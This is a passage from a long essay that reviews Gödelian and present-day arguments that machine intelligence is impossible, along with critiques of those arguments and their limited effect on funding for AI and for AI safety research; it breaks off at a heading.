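But the mechanist may not know whether the machine is consistent. No program can correctly sort all machines into consistent and inconsistent ones. If Lucas requires his opponent always to get this right, he is assuming that people can do something no program can, which is what he set out to prove. A machine could also play Lucas's side of the game, since asking the question and drawing the conclusion are both mechanical.

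Krajewski turns this objection into a theorem. Suppose Lucas has a fixed method that takes any machine's program and returns a sentence of arithmetic that the machine, if consistent, never asserts. If a program can carry out this method, someone could build a new machine that applies the method to every possible program and asserts all the answers. If those answers never contradicted one another, the new machine would be consistent, so the method, applied to the new machine's program, would return a sentence that the new machine never asserts. But the new machine asserts everything the method returns. The answers must therefore contradict one another, and anyone who accepts them all is inconsistent.

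In a 1996 talk, Lucas answered this objection by denying that a program can carry out his method. After adding infinitely many Gödel sentences to a system, one can add another for the enlarged system, and keep going. Keeping track of the stages requires names for larger and larger infinite numbers, and no program can supply them all. Lucas said that people invent new names "by the exercise of ingenuity". Perhaps they do, but nobody has shown that they can do so indefinitely. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had argued in 1979 that every person would eventually run out of names too.

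There is also reason to doubt that a blind spot of this kind marks something as a machine, because people can have one too. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but that doesn't make Lucas a different kind of thing from other people.

In *Satan stultified*, a reply to Benacerraf first published in 1968, Lucas (2003) conceded that his argument needed philosophical premises as well as mathematical ones. The concession is important because the claim that people can always see their own consistency lacks the theorem's mathematical certainty.

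### Penrose's versions

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two popular books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He applied it to the methods of proof that mathematicians share, so the limitations of any one person mattered less. He relied mainly on Turing's theorem that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. The same theorem limits how far anyone can verify the safety of an arbitrary program.

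An algorithm is sound if it proves only true statements. In his second book, Penrose first argued that mathematicians do not find truths by using an algorithm they can know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this, since anyone who knew an algorithm was sound would know that its Gödel sentence was true. But mathematicians might still be using a sound algorithm without being able to know it is sound.

Penrose thought it very unlikely that mathematicians rely on rules whose soundness they can't recognize, because they build proofs from steps that anyone can see are correct. He also doubted that natural selection would have given early humans an algorithm good enough for modern set theory. Chalmers answered that a simulation of a brain would look nothing like a list of axioms and rules, and that there is no reason to expect anyone to see by inspection that it was sound. The same is true of today's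 neural networks, whose developers can read all the weights and still can't say in general which statements the network will get right. Penrose admitted that his argument here concerned plausibility and that it was logically possible for mathematicians to rely on such rules.

He put more weight on a newer argument, which most of his critics overlooked. It runs roughly as follows. Suppose my methods of proof are exactly those of a system F. I trust my methods, so F must be sound. Adding the true statement "I am F" to F gives a system F′ that is also sound, so the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But I worked this out using only F's methods and the assumption that I am F, which is all that F′ contains. So F′ has in effect proved its own Gödel sentence, which is impossible. Therefore I am not F, or any other formal system.

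Chalmers thought this argument much better than the earlier ones, but located the error in the words "I trust my methods". Using an argument suggested by Daryl McCullough, he showed that certainty about one's own consistency leads to a contradiction even for a thinker that is not a machine. A thinker who believed the sentence "I do not believe this sentence" would, on noticing that belief, hold contradictory beliefs. So the thinker can reason, "If I am consistent, I don't believe this sentence, and then the sentence is true." A thinker who is certain of being consistent will conclude that the sentence is true, and so will believe it and be inconsistent. The contradiction that Penrose found is therefore no evidence against mechanism, because the certainty alone produces it.

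Penrose (1996) replied that the paradox disappears if the thinker's official conclusions are limited to statements that a particular computation never stops, which excludes the sentence about belief. Krajewski answers that even then one can avoid the contradiction either by denying that the mind is equivalent to F, as Penrose does, or by denying that we know F to be sound. Penrose gave no proof that rules out the second option. Krajewski also reports that the philosopher Peter Koellner has put both Lucas's and Penrose's arguments into a formal theory of knowledge, and that they fail there.

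Solomon Feferman, a leading logician at Stanford, agreed with Penrose that a computational model of the mind was extremely implausible, but wrote in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995) that the argument "does nothing for me personally to bolster that point of view". He also listed a series of technical mistakes, including Penrose's claim that a consistent system always stays consistent when one adds the statement that it is consistent.

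Feferman's counterexample starts with Peano arithmetic and adds the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. By Gödel's second theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot disprove this axiom, so the enlarged system is consistent. But adding the statement that the enlarged system is consistent produces an inconsistent system, because that statement implies that Peano arithmetic, which is part of the enlarged system, is consistent, and this contradicts the false axiom.

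Penrose accepted the corrections, and Feferman agreed that they did not affect Penrose's main argument. But the corrections show how easily a first-rate mathematician can misjudge which systems are consistent, and Penrose's case depended on mathematicians' ability to see this. The AI researcher Drew McDermott made a similar point using Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-color theorem, which had a flaw that went unnoticed for 11 years. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such errors and that he was concerned with what they can see in principle.

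### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel believed as firmly as Lucas that the mind is not a machine, but he claimed less for his theorem. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are problems about whole-number solutions of equations that no human proof could settle, or both. He didn't believe such problems exist, but he knew he had not ruled them out.

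Gödel added that, under the second possibility, a machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist, and people might even discover it by experiment, but they could never prove that it was equivalent or that everything it produced was correct. The theorems support little more than this. They exclude only the case in which the mind is equivalent to a consistent machine and can also prove that machine's consistency.

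### Why funders could ignore it

No well-known AI program seems to have lost funding because of the Gödelian argument. The timing also makes a large effect unlikely. ARPA began supporting AI on a large scale a year after Lucas published, and the AI winter of the late 1980s had already begun when Penrose's first book appeared in 1989.

Some people close to research funders knew the argument. The statistician I. J. Good listed the Science Research Council's site at Chilton as one of his affiliations on *Human and Machine Logic* (Good, 2003; first published in 1967), a paper about Lucas. In it, he noted that a person will believe the Gödel sentence only if they believe the system is consistent. In 1973 the same council published Lighthill's report, whose main technical complaint was the combinatorial explosion. That complaint concerned programs that researchers were asking the council to support.

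Lucas gave sponsors little reason to worry. He wrote that people could, or one day would, build machines to reproduce any particular piece of mindlike behavior, and that a machine might outdo a human mind "in nearly all respects". He denied that a single machine could do everything, but no funder was paying for a machine that could prove its own Gödel sentence.

Lucas also wrote that a machine might begin to have a mind of its own if it became so complex that its behavior no longer followed from its parts. He would then say that its builders had created a mind and that it was no longer a machine. An AI laboratory could have accepted this view without changing its plans.

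Penrose is the clearest example of someone whose mind the argument changed. He recalls that his views were probably close to what people now call strong AI until he took a logic course at Cambridge as a graduate student in 1952 or 1953. Learning what Gödel had proved convinced him that human understanding goes beyond computation. His books may have turned some readers away from AI, but it would be very hard to find out how many.

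### A quantum theory of mind

Penrose's later work on consciousness follows from that conviction. He is a materialist, so he thinks minds are a product of physics. If mathematical understanding is not computable, some physical process in the brain must not be computable either. The known laws of physics didn't seem to include such a process. Even quantum computers, though much faster on some problems, can't solve anything that an ordinary computer couldn't solve with enough time and memory. Penrose therefore looked for new physics in the least understood part of quantum theory.

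Quantum theory allows a particle to be in a combination of two places at once, but anyone who measures it finds it in one place. Penrose proposed that gravity causes this change, which physicists call collapse. On his proposal, the combination lasts for roughly

t = ħ / E,

where ħ is a constant of quantum theory and E is a measure of the gravitational difference between the two arrangements of matter. A larger difference makes the collapse come sooner. Penrose suggested that the outcome of a collapse might not be computable.

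Stuart Hameroff, an anesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, suggested where in the brain this might happen. He had been interested in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, long before he met Penrose. In the theory the two men published in the mid-1990s, microtubules in nerve cells hold quantum combinations together, and each organized collapse produces a moment of consciousness.

The theory found an audience at a series of conferences on consciousness that Hameroff helped to start in Tucson in 1994. In April 1996, The Times Higher Education Supplement (1996) covered quantum effects alongside conscious machines in a special issue on the science of consciousness. The University of Arizona later set up a Center for Consciousness Studies with money from the Fetzer Institute, a private foundation interested in spirituality. The money was for studying consciousness, and there is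 no reason to think that AI laboratories would otherwise have received it.

Many scientists doubted that the brain could work this way. The physicist Stanley Klein objected that the brain is too warm and its proteins too floppy for quantum effects to be easy to find there. In 2000 Max Tegmark calculated that quantum combinations in microtubules would break down in about a ten-trillionth of a second, far too fast to affect nerve cells. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed Tegmark's assumptions and calculated a much longer time, though still less than a thousandth of a second.

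Recent experiments have tested parts of the theory. In some models of gravity-related collapse, particles should give off faint radiation. Physicists at the underground Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy looked for it and reported in 2020 that they had found too little for the simplest model to be right. Penrose's own proposal doesn't specify how a collapse unfolds, so it may survive. In 2024 a group at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that binds to microtubules and found that they took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anesthetic gas. This suggests microtubules may play some part in how anesthetics work, but it is weak evidence of quantum effects because the drug could act in many other ways.

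None of these results bears on the Gödelian argument. Even if someone proved that consciousness depends on quantum effects in microtubules, those effects might still be computable. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* (2020) calls the argument from Gödel fallacious and treats the quantum theory as a separate issue. Penrose says he has reasons for the theory besides the Gödelian argument. Chalmers, however, thinks that a reader who rejects that argument has little reason left to accept the quantum theory. He adds that it is no easier to see why quantum processes in microtubules should produce experience than why computation should.

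### Can machines do creative mathematics?

Many people took a simpler lesson from Gödel, that machines can't do creative mathematics. Lucas encouraged this view in his 1961 paper by contrasting the living mind with "formal, ossified, dead" systems. He later argued that Gödel's theorem leaves room for originality because it shows that being reasonable is more than following rules. Even Feferman, who rejected Penrose's argument, wrote in 1995 that mathematicians find proofs through insight and inspiration, and that machines cannot share this kind of understanding.

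A mathematical result from 2026 refutes the popular view. Live Science (2026) reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that OpenAI had published a solution in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that a smooth flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

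According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the flow can blow up with no outside force, which Terence Tao (2026) discussed in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. Buckmaster and Alpöge also relied heavily on AI, so AI did a large part of the mathematics regardless of who deserves the credit.

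The same month, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. This result is more closely connected to Gödel. Logicians had shown that the hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that a certain equation has no whole-number solutions. Until someone proved it, it could have been one of the absolutely unsolvable problems that Gödel described in 1951.

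Gödel's theorems never ruled out a machine proving results like these. The Navier–Stokes proofs have versions that a computer can check step by step, so the results follow from the axioms of an ordinary formal system. A program that listed every possible proof in order of length would eventually have found them, but the number of possible proofs grows so quickly with length that the search would have taken impractically long. People doubted that a machine could find such proofs without trying every possibility, and Gödel's theorems don't address that question.

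For the same reason, the new proofs don't refute Lucas. He claimed that a consistent machine cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, and that is still true of every AI system that corresponds to a consistent formal system. It is still an open question whether people can do better with the Gödel sentence of a system that matches their own abilities. More theorems from machines won't settle it, because the answer depends on what people can know about their own consistency.

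### The verdict

The defensible part of Lucas and Penrose's case is that if we are consistent machines, we cannot prove the consistency of the particular machines we are. This is a limit on self-knowledge, but it does not show that minds are more than machines. A machine could have the same limit and still do any job that people do.

Without the Gödelian argument, AI would almost certainly have received the same money from the same sponsors. Hameroff would probably have gone on studying microtubules without Penrose, but the idea that they make the mind noncomputable would have attracted far less attention. Lucas expected machines to outperform people at almost everything, so his argument gave funders no reason to doubt that AI could become powerful enough to be dangerous.

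## Present-day arguments that machine intelligence is out of reach

Most current critics of AI write about language models, and few rely on Gödel's theorems. Many accept that a computer could in principle do what a brain does, but doubt that training a network on data can achieve this. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts well-known arguments by the kind of limit they claim. Penrose claims that no ordinary computer could do what human minds do. The philosopher Jerry Fodor worried that a computer would take impractically long to work out which facts matter in a situation. Other critics say that a network cannot represent the solution to a task, or that language is not a computational process at all. But surprisingly many arguments, including some that sound more sweeping, amount to the claim that networks cannot learn human-level language from a realistic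 amount of data.

Claims about learning are easier to test than Lucas's argument was, because people keep training larger networks and measuring what they can do.

### What AI systems could do by late 2026

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. In its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR estimates that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months.

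Humanity's Last Exam is a test of difficult questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues described it in a paper of the same name in early 2025, the best model scored 8 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent when allowed to use tools.

Both measures have limits. METR's tasks are mostly about software and have checkable answers, and a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable. Neither measure shows whether a system understands anything or thinks as people do, which is what several critics mainly care about.

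### A proof that learning human behavior is intractable

The most ambitious recent argument is a theorem that van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) published in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, but argue against the belief that machine learning will inevitably, and soon, produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad abilities of a person.

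The theorem assumes ideal conditions for an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia. The engineer can collect error-free examples that pair a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A program that behaves as people do is guaranteed to exist, and the engineer only has to find one that does slightly better than chance. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviors would be human-like in some situation, picking at random succeeds 1 percent of the time. The engineer's program has to beat that by a margin that doesn't shrink too quickly as situations become more complex. According to the theorem, no method can find such a program in a practical amount of time.

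The proof shows that a fast learning method would also solve a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable, given standard assumptions in complexity theory. The problem starts with strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program is guaranteed to predict every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to determine which is true.

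Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it on the labeled strings and test the resulting program on new ones. The labels would have a pattern if the program beat chance, and almost certainly would not if repeated attempts all failed. This would solve the hard problem quickly, so no such learning method can exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in "the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and they call existing systems "decoys". In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI.

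The proof's weak point is the step from human behavior to labeled strings. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof needs a method that can learn from any data that a computer can generate quickly. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behavior, which is only one, highly structured kind of data. For example, a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs have regularities that random dots lack. A method could exploit this structure and still fail on strings labeled by a cryptographic function, which nobody expects it to learn.

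Guerzhoy adds that replacing "human behavior" in the proof with "the labels of photographs" would lead to the conclusion that networks cannot learn to recognize images. Networks have been learning that task since 2012. The same substitution would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Repairing the proof would require defining human-like behavior mathematically and showing that data on human behavior in particular is hard to learn from. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning such behavior is practical.

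The broader conclusion is harder to believe because human brains are physical systems produced by a physical process. In the later paper, Guerzhoy argues that if no physical process could practically produce creatures with human-level language, then either people exist through an exponentially unlikely accident or one of the standard assumptions of complexity theory is false. Evolution didn't learn from recordings of human behavior, so the existence of human brains doesn't contradict the theorem itself, but it is a good reason to doubt that every way of making a human-level mind is intractable.

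Some of van Rooij and colleagues' conclusions have already proved wrong. They wrote that existing systems do not meet even the theorem's low standard of slightly beating chance. But predicting what a person will write next is a case of learning human behavior, and language models do it far better than chance. Their predictions also improve when they have more of the preceding text, even though this makes the situation more complex. The claim that performance "cannot scale up" is hard to reconcile with the results from METR and Humanity's Last Exam.

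Those results can't show that any system has a human-like mind. A model that answers exam questions better than any one person is unlike a person in that respect. Van Rooij and colleagues say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. That claim is nearly impossible to refute, since some difference will always turn up. The claim also matters little to a funder who wants to know what the machine can do.

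The theorem most resembles Minsky and Papert's perceptron theorems, which were also correct but which readers applied too widely. But the perceptron theorems described machines that people were building at the time, and those machines did fail on parity and connectedness. The newer theorem covers every learning method and does not specifically address the data that AI companies use.

### The octopus and the bear

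The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language, and text contains only the words.

They illustrated the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict how B will reply. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A describes a newly built coconut catapult and asks about B's experience of making one. The octopus can't picture the device, but it can reply convincingly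 with general praise. Later, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't give useful advice, and A finds out too late that the messages aren't from B.

Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the question about the bear and got fluent but useless replies. Current models give sensible advice about bears, and about new devices that a user describes for the first time. The prediction in the octopus story was therefore wrong, at least for a system trained on far more than two people's messages. People have written at length about bears, sticks and how one affects the other, so text alone contains much of what A needed to know.

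Such evidence can't test the claim about meaning itself. If meaning is by definition a link between words and things outside language, a good answer doesn't prove that the link exists. Bender and Koller also limited the claim to systems trained only on text, and did not rule out systems that also learn from pictures or other evidence about the world. Leading models now train on images and on people's reactions to their answers, so even if the argument is correct, it may no longer apply to the systems in use.

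A related argument uses the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues introduced in 2021 to describe systems that stitch together likely sequences of words without regard to meaning. Guerzhoy reads it as comparing language models to simpler statistical models that predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. Those older models provably cannot do some tasks, such as adding two numbers of arbitrary length, because the digits they need can be too far back. The comparison fits a language model early in its training better than it fits a large, fully trained one.

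Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen is the earlier argument most like Bender and Koller's octopus. In both cases the words are familiar, but the machine lacks something that readers bring to them. Bar-Hillel thought this was knowledge, and a correct translation is evidence that a machine has it. Bender and Koller thought it was a connection to the world, which no particular answer would prove that a machine has.

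### Minds as complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that machine intelligence is out of reach. They reason that human intelligence belongs to a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically well enough to run them on a computer.

Landgrebe and Smith define a complex system as one with many parts that change how they interact, boundaries that shift, and a tendency to keep entering states unlike any before. The results of a roulette wheel follow the same distribution every night, so a gambler can learn what to expect from a long enough record. Conversations have no fixed distribution, because people coin words, change the subject and refer to things that happened that morning. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no sample of past conversations represents future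 ones, so a machine trained on the sample will not be able to cope with future ones.

Their description of conversation is reasonable, but it also applies to people. A child learns from a limited sample of past talk and then manages new conversations. They also confuse predicting a system with producing similar behavior. Meteorologists cannot predict the weather on a particular day next year, yet their programs can simulate a year of realistic weather. Similarly, a machine can talk well without predicting what any particular person would have said.

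Landgrebe and Smith also made a testable prediction. In *There is no general AI* (2019), they argued that for mathematical reasons no computer could master the variety of human dialogue, so none could pass Turing's test by being indistinguishable from a person in conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a version of the test in which judges chatted with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes. When the researchers instructed the language model GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular personality, judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Five minutes is short, and Landgrebe and Smith could demand a longer test, but they had expected computers to handle conversation only in narrow settings, and current models can talk about nearly anything.

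Like Dreyfus, Landgrebe and Smith argue that human situations are too open-ended to formalize. But Dreyfus left room for a very different kind of machine, while they also rule out networks that learn from examples. Their conclusion is therefore stronger and easier to refute, because they cannot say that any successful machine was of a kind they had exempted.

### Marcus and LeCun on the limits of language models

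Two of the best-known critics of language models think that machines can become intelligent by another method. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalize poorly beyond the range of their training examples. In one early demonstration, he trained a network to copy binary numbers using only even numbers, which always end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it copied the other digits but still ended with 0. A person would have seen the rule "copy the input", but the network had learned each digit separately and had learned to always output 0 for the last one.

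Marcus's remedy is to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In a 2022 article, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he argued that larger networks would not solve the problem. His view gained support in August 2025, when the language model GPT-5 disappointed many users and some American officials said that fears of rapid progress had been wrong.

The prediction of a wall has failed so far. In 2022 Marcus also offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would not reach human level by 2029, and listed five tests, including following a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. AI systems already write checkable versions of many new proofs, but cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen still looks much harder.

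Marcus's case for hybrids is stronger. Current systems write and run programs, search databases and use proof checkers, and these tools all work on explicit symbols. But large networks learned to use them through more of the kind of training Marcus thought inadequate, and engineers did not have to build symbols into the networks. Like Minsky and Papert, Marcus thinks networks need structure that training will not supply. They could prove their main results, but his evidence comes from particular networks, and later networks often pass the tests that earlier ones failed.

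Yann LeCun, whose group built the network that read zip codes in 1989, has spent most of his career on neural networks. His objection is to language models that produce text one piece at a time. One of his arguments is arithmetical. If each word has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n words stays on course with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If a model gets one word in a thousand wrong, a 1,000-word answer would be right about 37 percent of the time, and a 10,000-word answer less than once in 20,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model can't recover from them. If the model notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, the 1,000-word answer is right about 90 percent of the time. Models trained to check their own work repair many of their mistakes, which is partly why they can now complete tasks that take a person days.

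LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. In 2022 he proposed systems built around a world model, a component that predicts what will happen next and what an action would change. People and animals learn such models mostly by watching and acting. Guerzhoy classifies LeCun's argument as a claim about learning, because a large enough network could represent a world model and the only doubt is whether it can learn one from text.

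In a 2022 interview, LeCun gave an unusually clear example of something he thought language models couldn't learn from text. If someone pushes a table with an object on it, the object moves too. He said that no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, language models were correctly predicting that the object would move. The example was badly chosen, but LeCun may still be right about the limits of learning from text for tasks such as folding laundry or repairing a pipe, which tests like Humanity's Last Exam don't measure.

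*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) makes a similar case about learning. It proposes a system that learns partly by observing and partly by acting, with internal signals that control when it switches between the two. Animals learn this way all their lives, whereas developers do most of a language model's training before anyone uses it. Models' success in completing tasks that are long by METR's measure weakens the suggestion that such learning is necessary for most intellectual work, but it doesn't refute the paper's case, because a model can be very capable without learning the way people do.

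LeCun emphasizes experience much as Dreyfus did, but he expects digital computers to acquire common sense from video and from acting in the world.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published an experiment that many people took as proof of the skeptics' case. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They worried that such models might have seen the questions in standard mathematics tests during training. So they used four puzzles that they could make harder step by step without changing the rules:

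| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | About 4 of each color (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
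| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of n blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Grows roughly in proportion to n | By 30 blocks |

The team mainly compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and DeepSeek-R1, with their non-reasoning counterparts. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model tried each size of puzzle 25 times, and a simulator checked every move. One illegal move made the attempt a failure. The exact point of collapse varied by model.

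On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used less text. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds scored zero on the hardest. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed completely, these models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the method for solving Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

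Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment largely written by the language model Claude Opus. Lawsen's most damaging point was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three, yet the experiment had marked the models wrong for failing. Lawsen also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions could not fit in the space allowed. Each move takes about 10 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so the limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for about 12 disks. When asked instead for a short program to print the 15-disk solution, several models wrote a correct one, though the test had too few trials for firm statistics.

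Apple's team then removed the unsolvable puzzles and the towers with more than 12 disks, and the main result held. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the models run out of space, and suggests that the models were cutting long answers short. That may explain some failures, but it doesn't explain why models typically made an illegal move early on, around move 40 with eight disks, or why a model tended to go wrong by about the fourth move of River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

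A sudden collapse is weaker evidence of a barrier than it looks. Each disk added to the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves, so even a small, constant error rate can produce a steep fall. A model that got each move right 99.3 percent of the time would solve five disks without a mistake in 80 percent of attempts, eight disks in 17 percent, and ten disks less than once in a thousand. DeepSeek-R1 solved eight disks 18 percent of the time. Such errors would also explain why giving the models the method didn't help, if they already knew it but failed to carry it out.

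Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out chance errors by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token, and its accuracy still collapsed. That setting removes random choices, but the model's probability estimates can still be wrong. Their finding that Claude sometimes failed earlier with 12 disks than with 10 is better evidence against chance errors, because a constant rate of slips would not produce that pattern. They suspect that models failed at River Crossing because the web has few examples of the larger puzzles. This fits Marcus's complaint that networks depend too much on having seen similar cases.

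The experiment showed that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures without tools. The suggestion that they faced fundamental barriers has been a poor forecast. Models now complete some programming tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours and involve far more than 255 steps. They do it partly by running programs and correcting their errors, which Apple's team excluded to test reasoning on its own. METR's results can't settle whether a model that relies on such tools really reasons.

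The closest precedent is Minsky and Papert's 1988 forecast about larger problems, which they based on very small networks. Apple's team measured the collapse directly in some of the best models available, but its result became outdated sooner because the models changed so quickly.

### Slow adoption is a different claim

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, often appear on lists of AI skeptics, but their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* makes no in-principle critique of machine intelligence. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

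Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish advances in AI methods from the products companies build with them, and both from the adoption of those products. Adoption is slow because organizations have to change how they work. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower in hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes are dangerous.

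They also argue that people can keep control of very capable systems. In their view, power matters more than intelligence, and people decide how much power to give a machine. They expect a growing share of human work to be specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

One part of the essay does set a limit on machines. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think the world is too uncertain for greater intelligence, human or machine, to help much with forecasting. The limit applies only to these two tasks, and their main argument doesn't depend on it.

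Better scores from METR or on Humanity's Last Exam don't refute the argument, because a model can be able to do a job for years before an employer reorganizes around it. User counts aren't decisive either. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and AI has spread remarkably fast, but asking a chatbot for a recipe changes much less than redesigning a hospital. The argument would be seriously weakened if AI took over most of the work in cautious industries within a few years, or if people lost control of systems they were trying to supervise.

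ALPAC made the most similar earlier argument, since it too was about use rather than what machines could ever do. But ALPAC concluded that its sponsors had no need for machine translation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor do not doubt that people will want AI.

### Skepticism that raises money

Investors now also fund people who doubt language models. LeCun left Meta, where he had led AI research for years, and started Advanced Machine Intelligence to build systems around world models. In March 2026 the company announced that it had raised $1.03 billion, although it had no product to sell.

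LeCun's reputation probably explains much of the investors' interest, and some of them may have wanted a stake in case language models stall. Still, the company exists because of his criticism. In the 1960s, rival approaches competed for the same few sponsors, but private investors have funded language models and their rivals at the same time. A critique of this kind can increase total spending on AI, because the people who pay for the alternative still expect machines to become intelligent.

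## How skeptical arguments have reached the funding of AI safety research

Doubts about language models helped LeCun raise money, but doubts about machine intelligence in general weaken the case for AI safety research. If very capable machines are impossible, nobody needs to learn how to control them, and if they are centuries away, the research isn't urgent.

Funders have heard both arguments for more than a decade. Doubts about AI probably delayed some early safety grants, but they seem to have had little effect since. The largest funder of safety research more than doubled its commitments in 2025, the same year White House advisers declared that fears of imminent general AI were wrong. It plans to commit roughly three times as much again in 2026.

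### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng gave the best-known version of the argument from distance in 2015. Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, was then working for the Chinese search company Baidu. He told Splinter, in an interview titled *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought either might become a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he saw no way to work on it productively now.

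Ng's objection was about timing, so it was not an in-principle critique. He thought computers would probably become creative some day, and he didn't rule out dangerous ones in the distant future. Translation programs had been given practically all the text that exists in both English and Chinese, he said, yet they translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI needed significantly different algorithms. Translation did need better ones, but the transformer appeared only two years later.

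A funder can estimate the value of a safety grant by multiplying the chance that dangerous AI arrives, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm the grant would prevent. Someone who accepts an in-principle critique sets the chance to zero, which makes the grant worthless. Ng's argument implied that dangerous AI was unlikely to arrive in the next few centuries and that work done in 2015 would prevent almost none of the harm.

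In an online discussion that March, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI), one commenter objected that Mars was a loaded comparison, because nobody can usefully work on overpopulation there until people have settled it, whereas researchers were already building AI. Another commenter reported a milder view from LeCun, who thought people should talk about the risks but not act on them yet.

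### How an early funder answered

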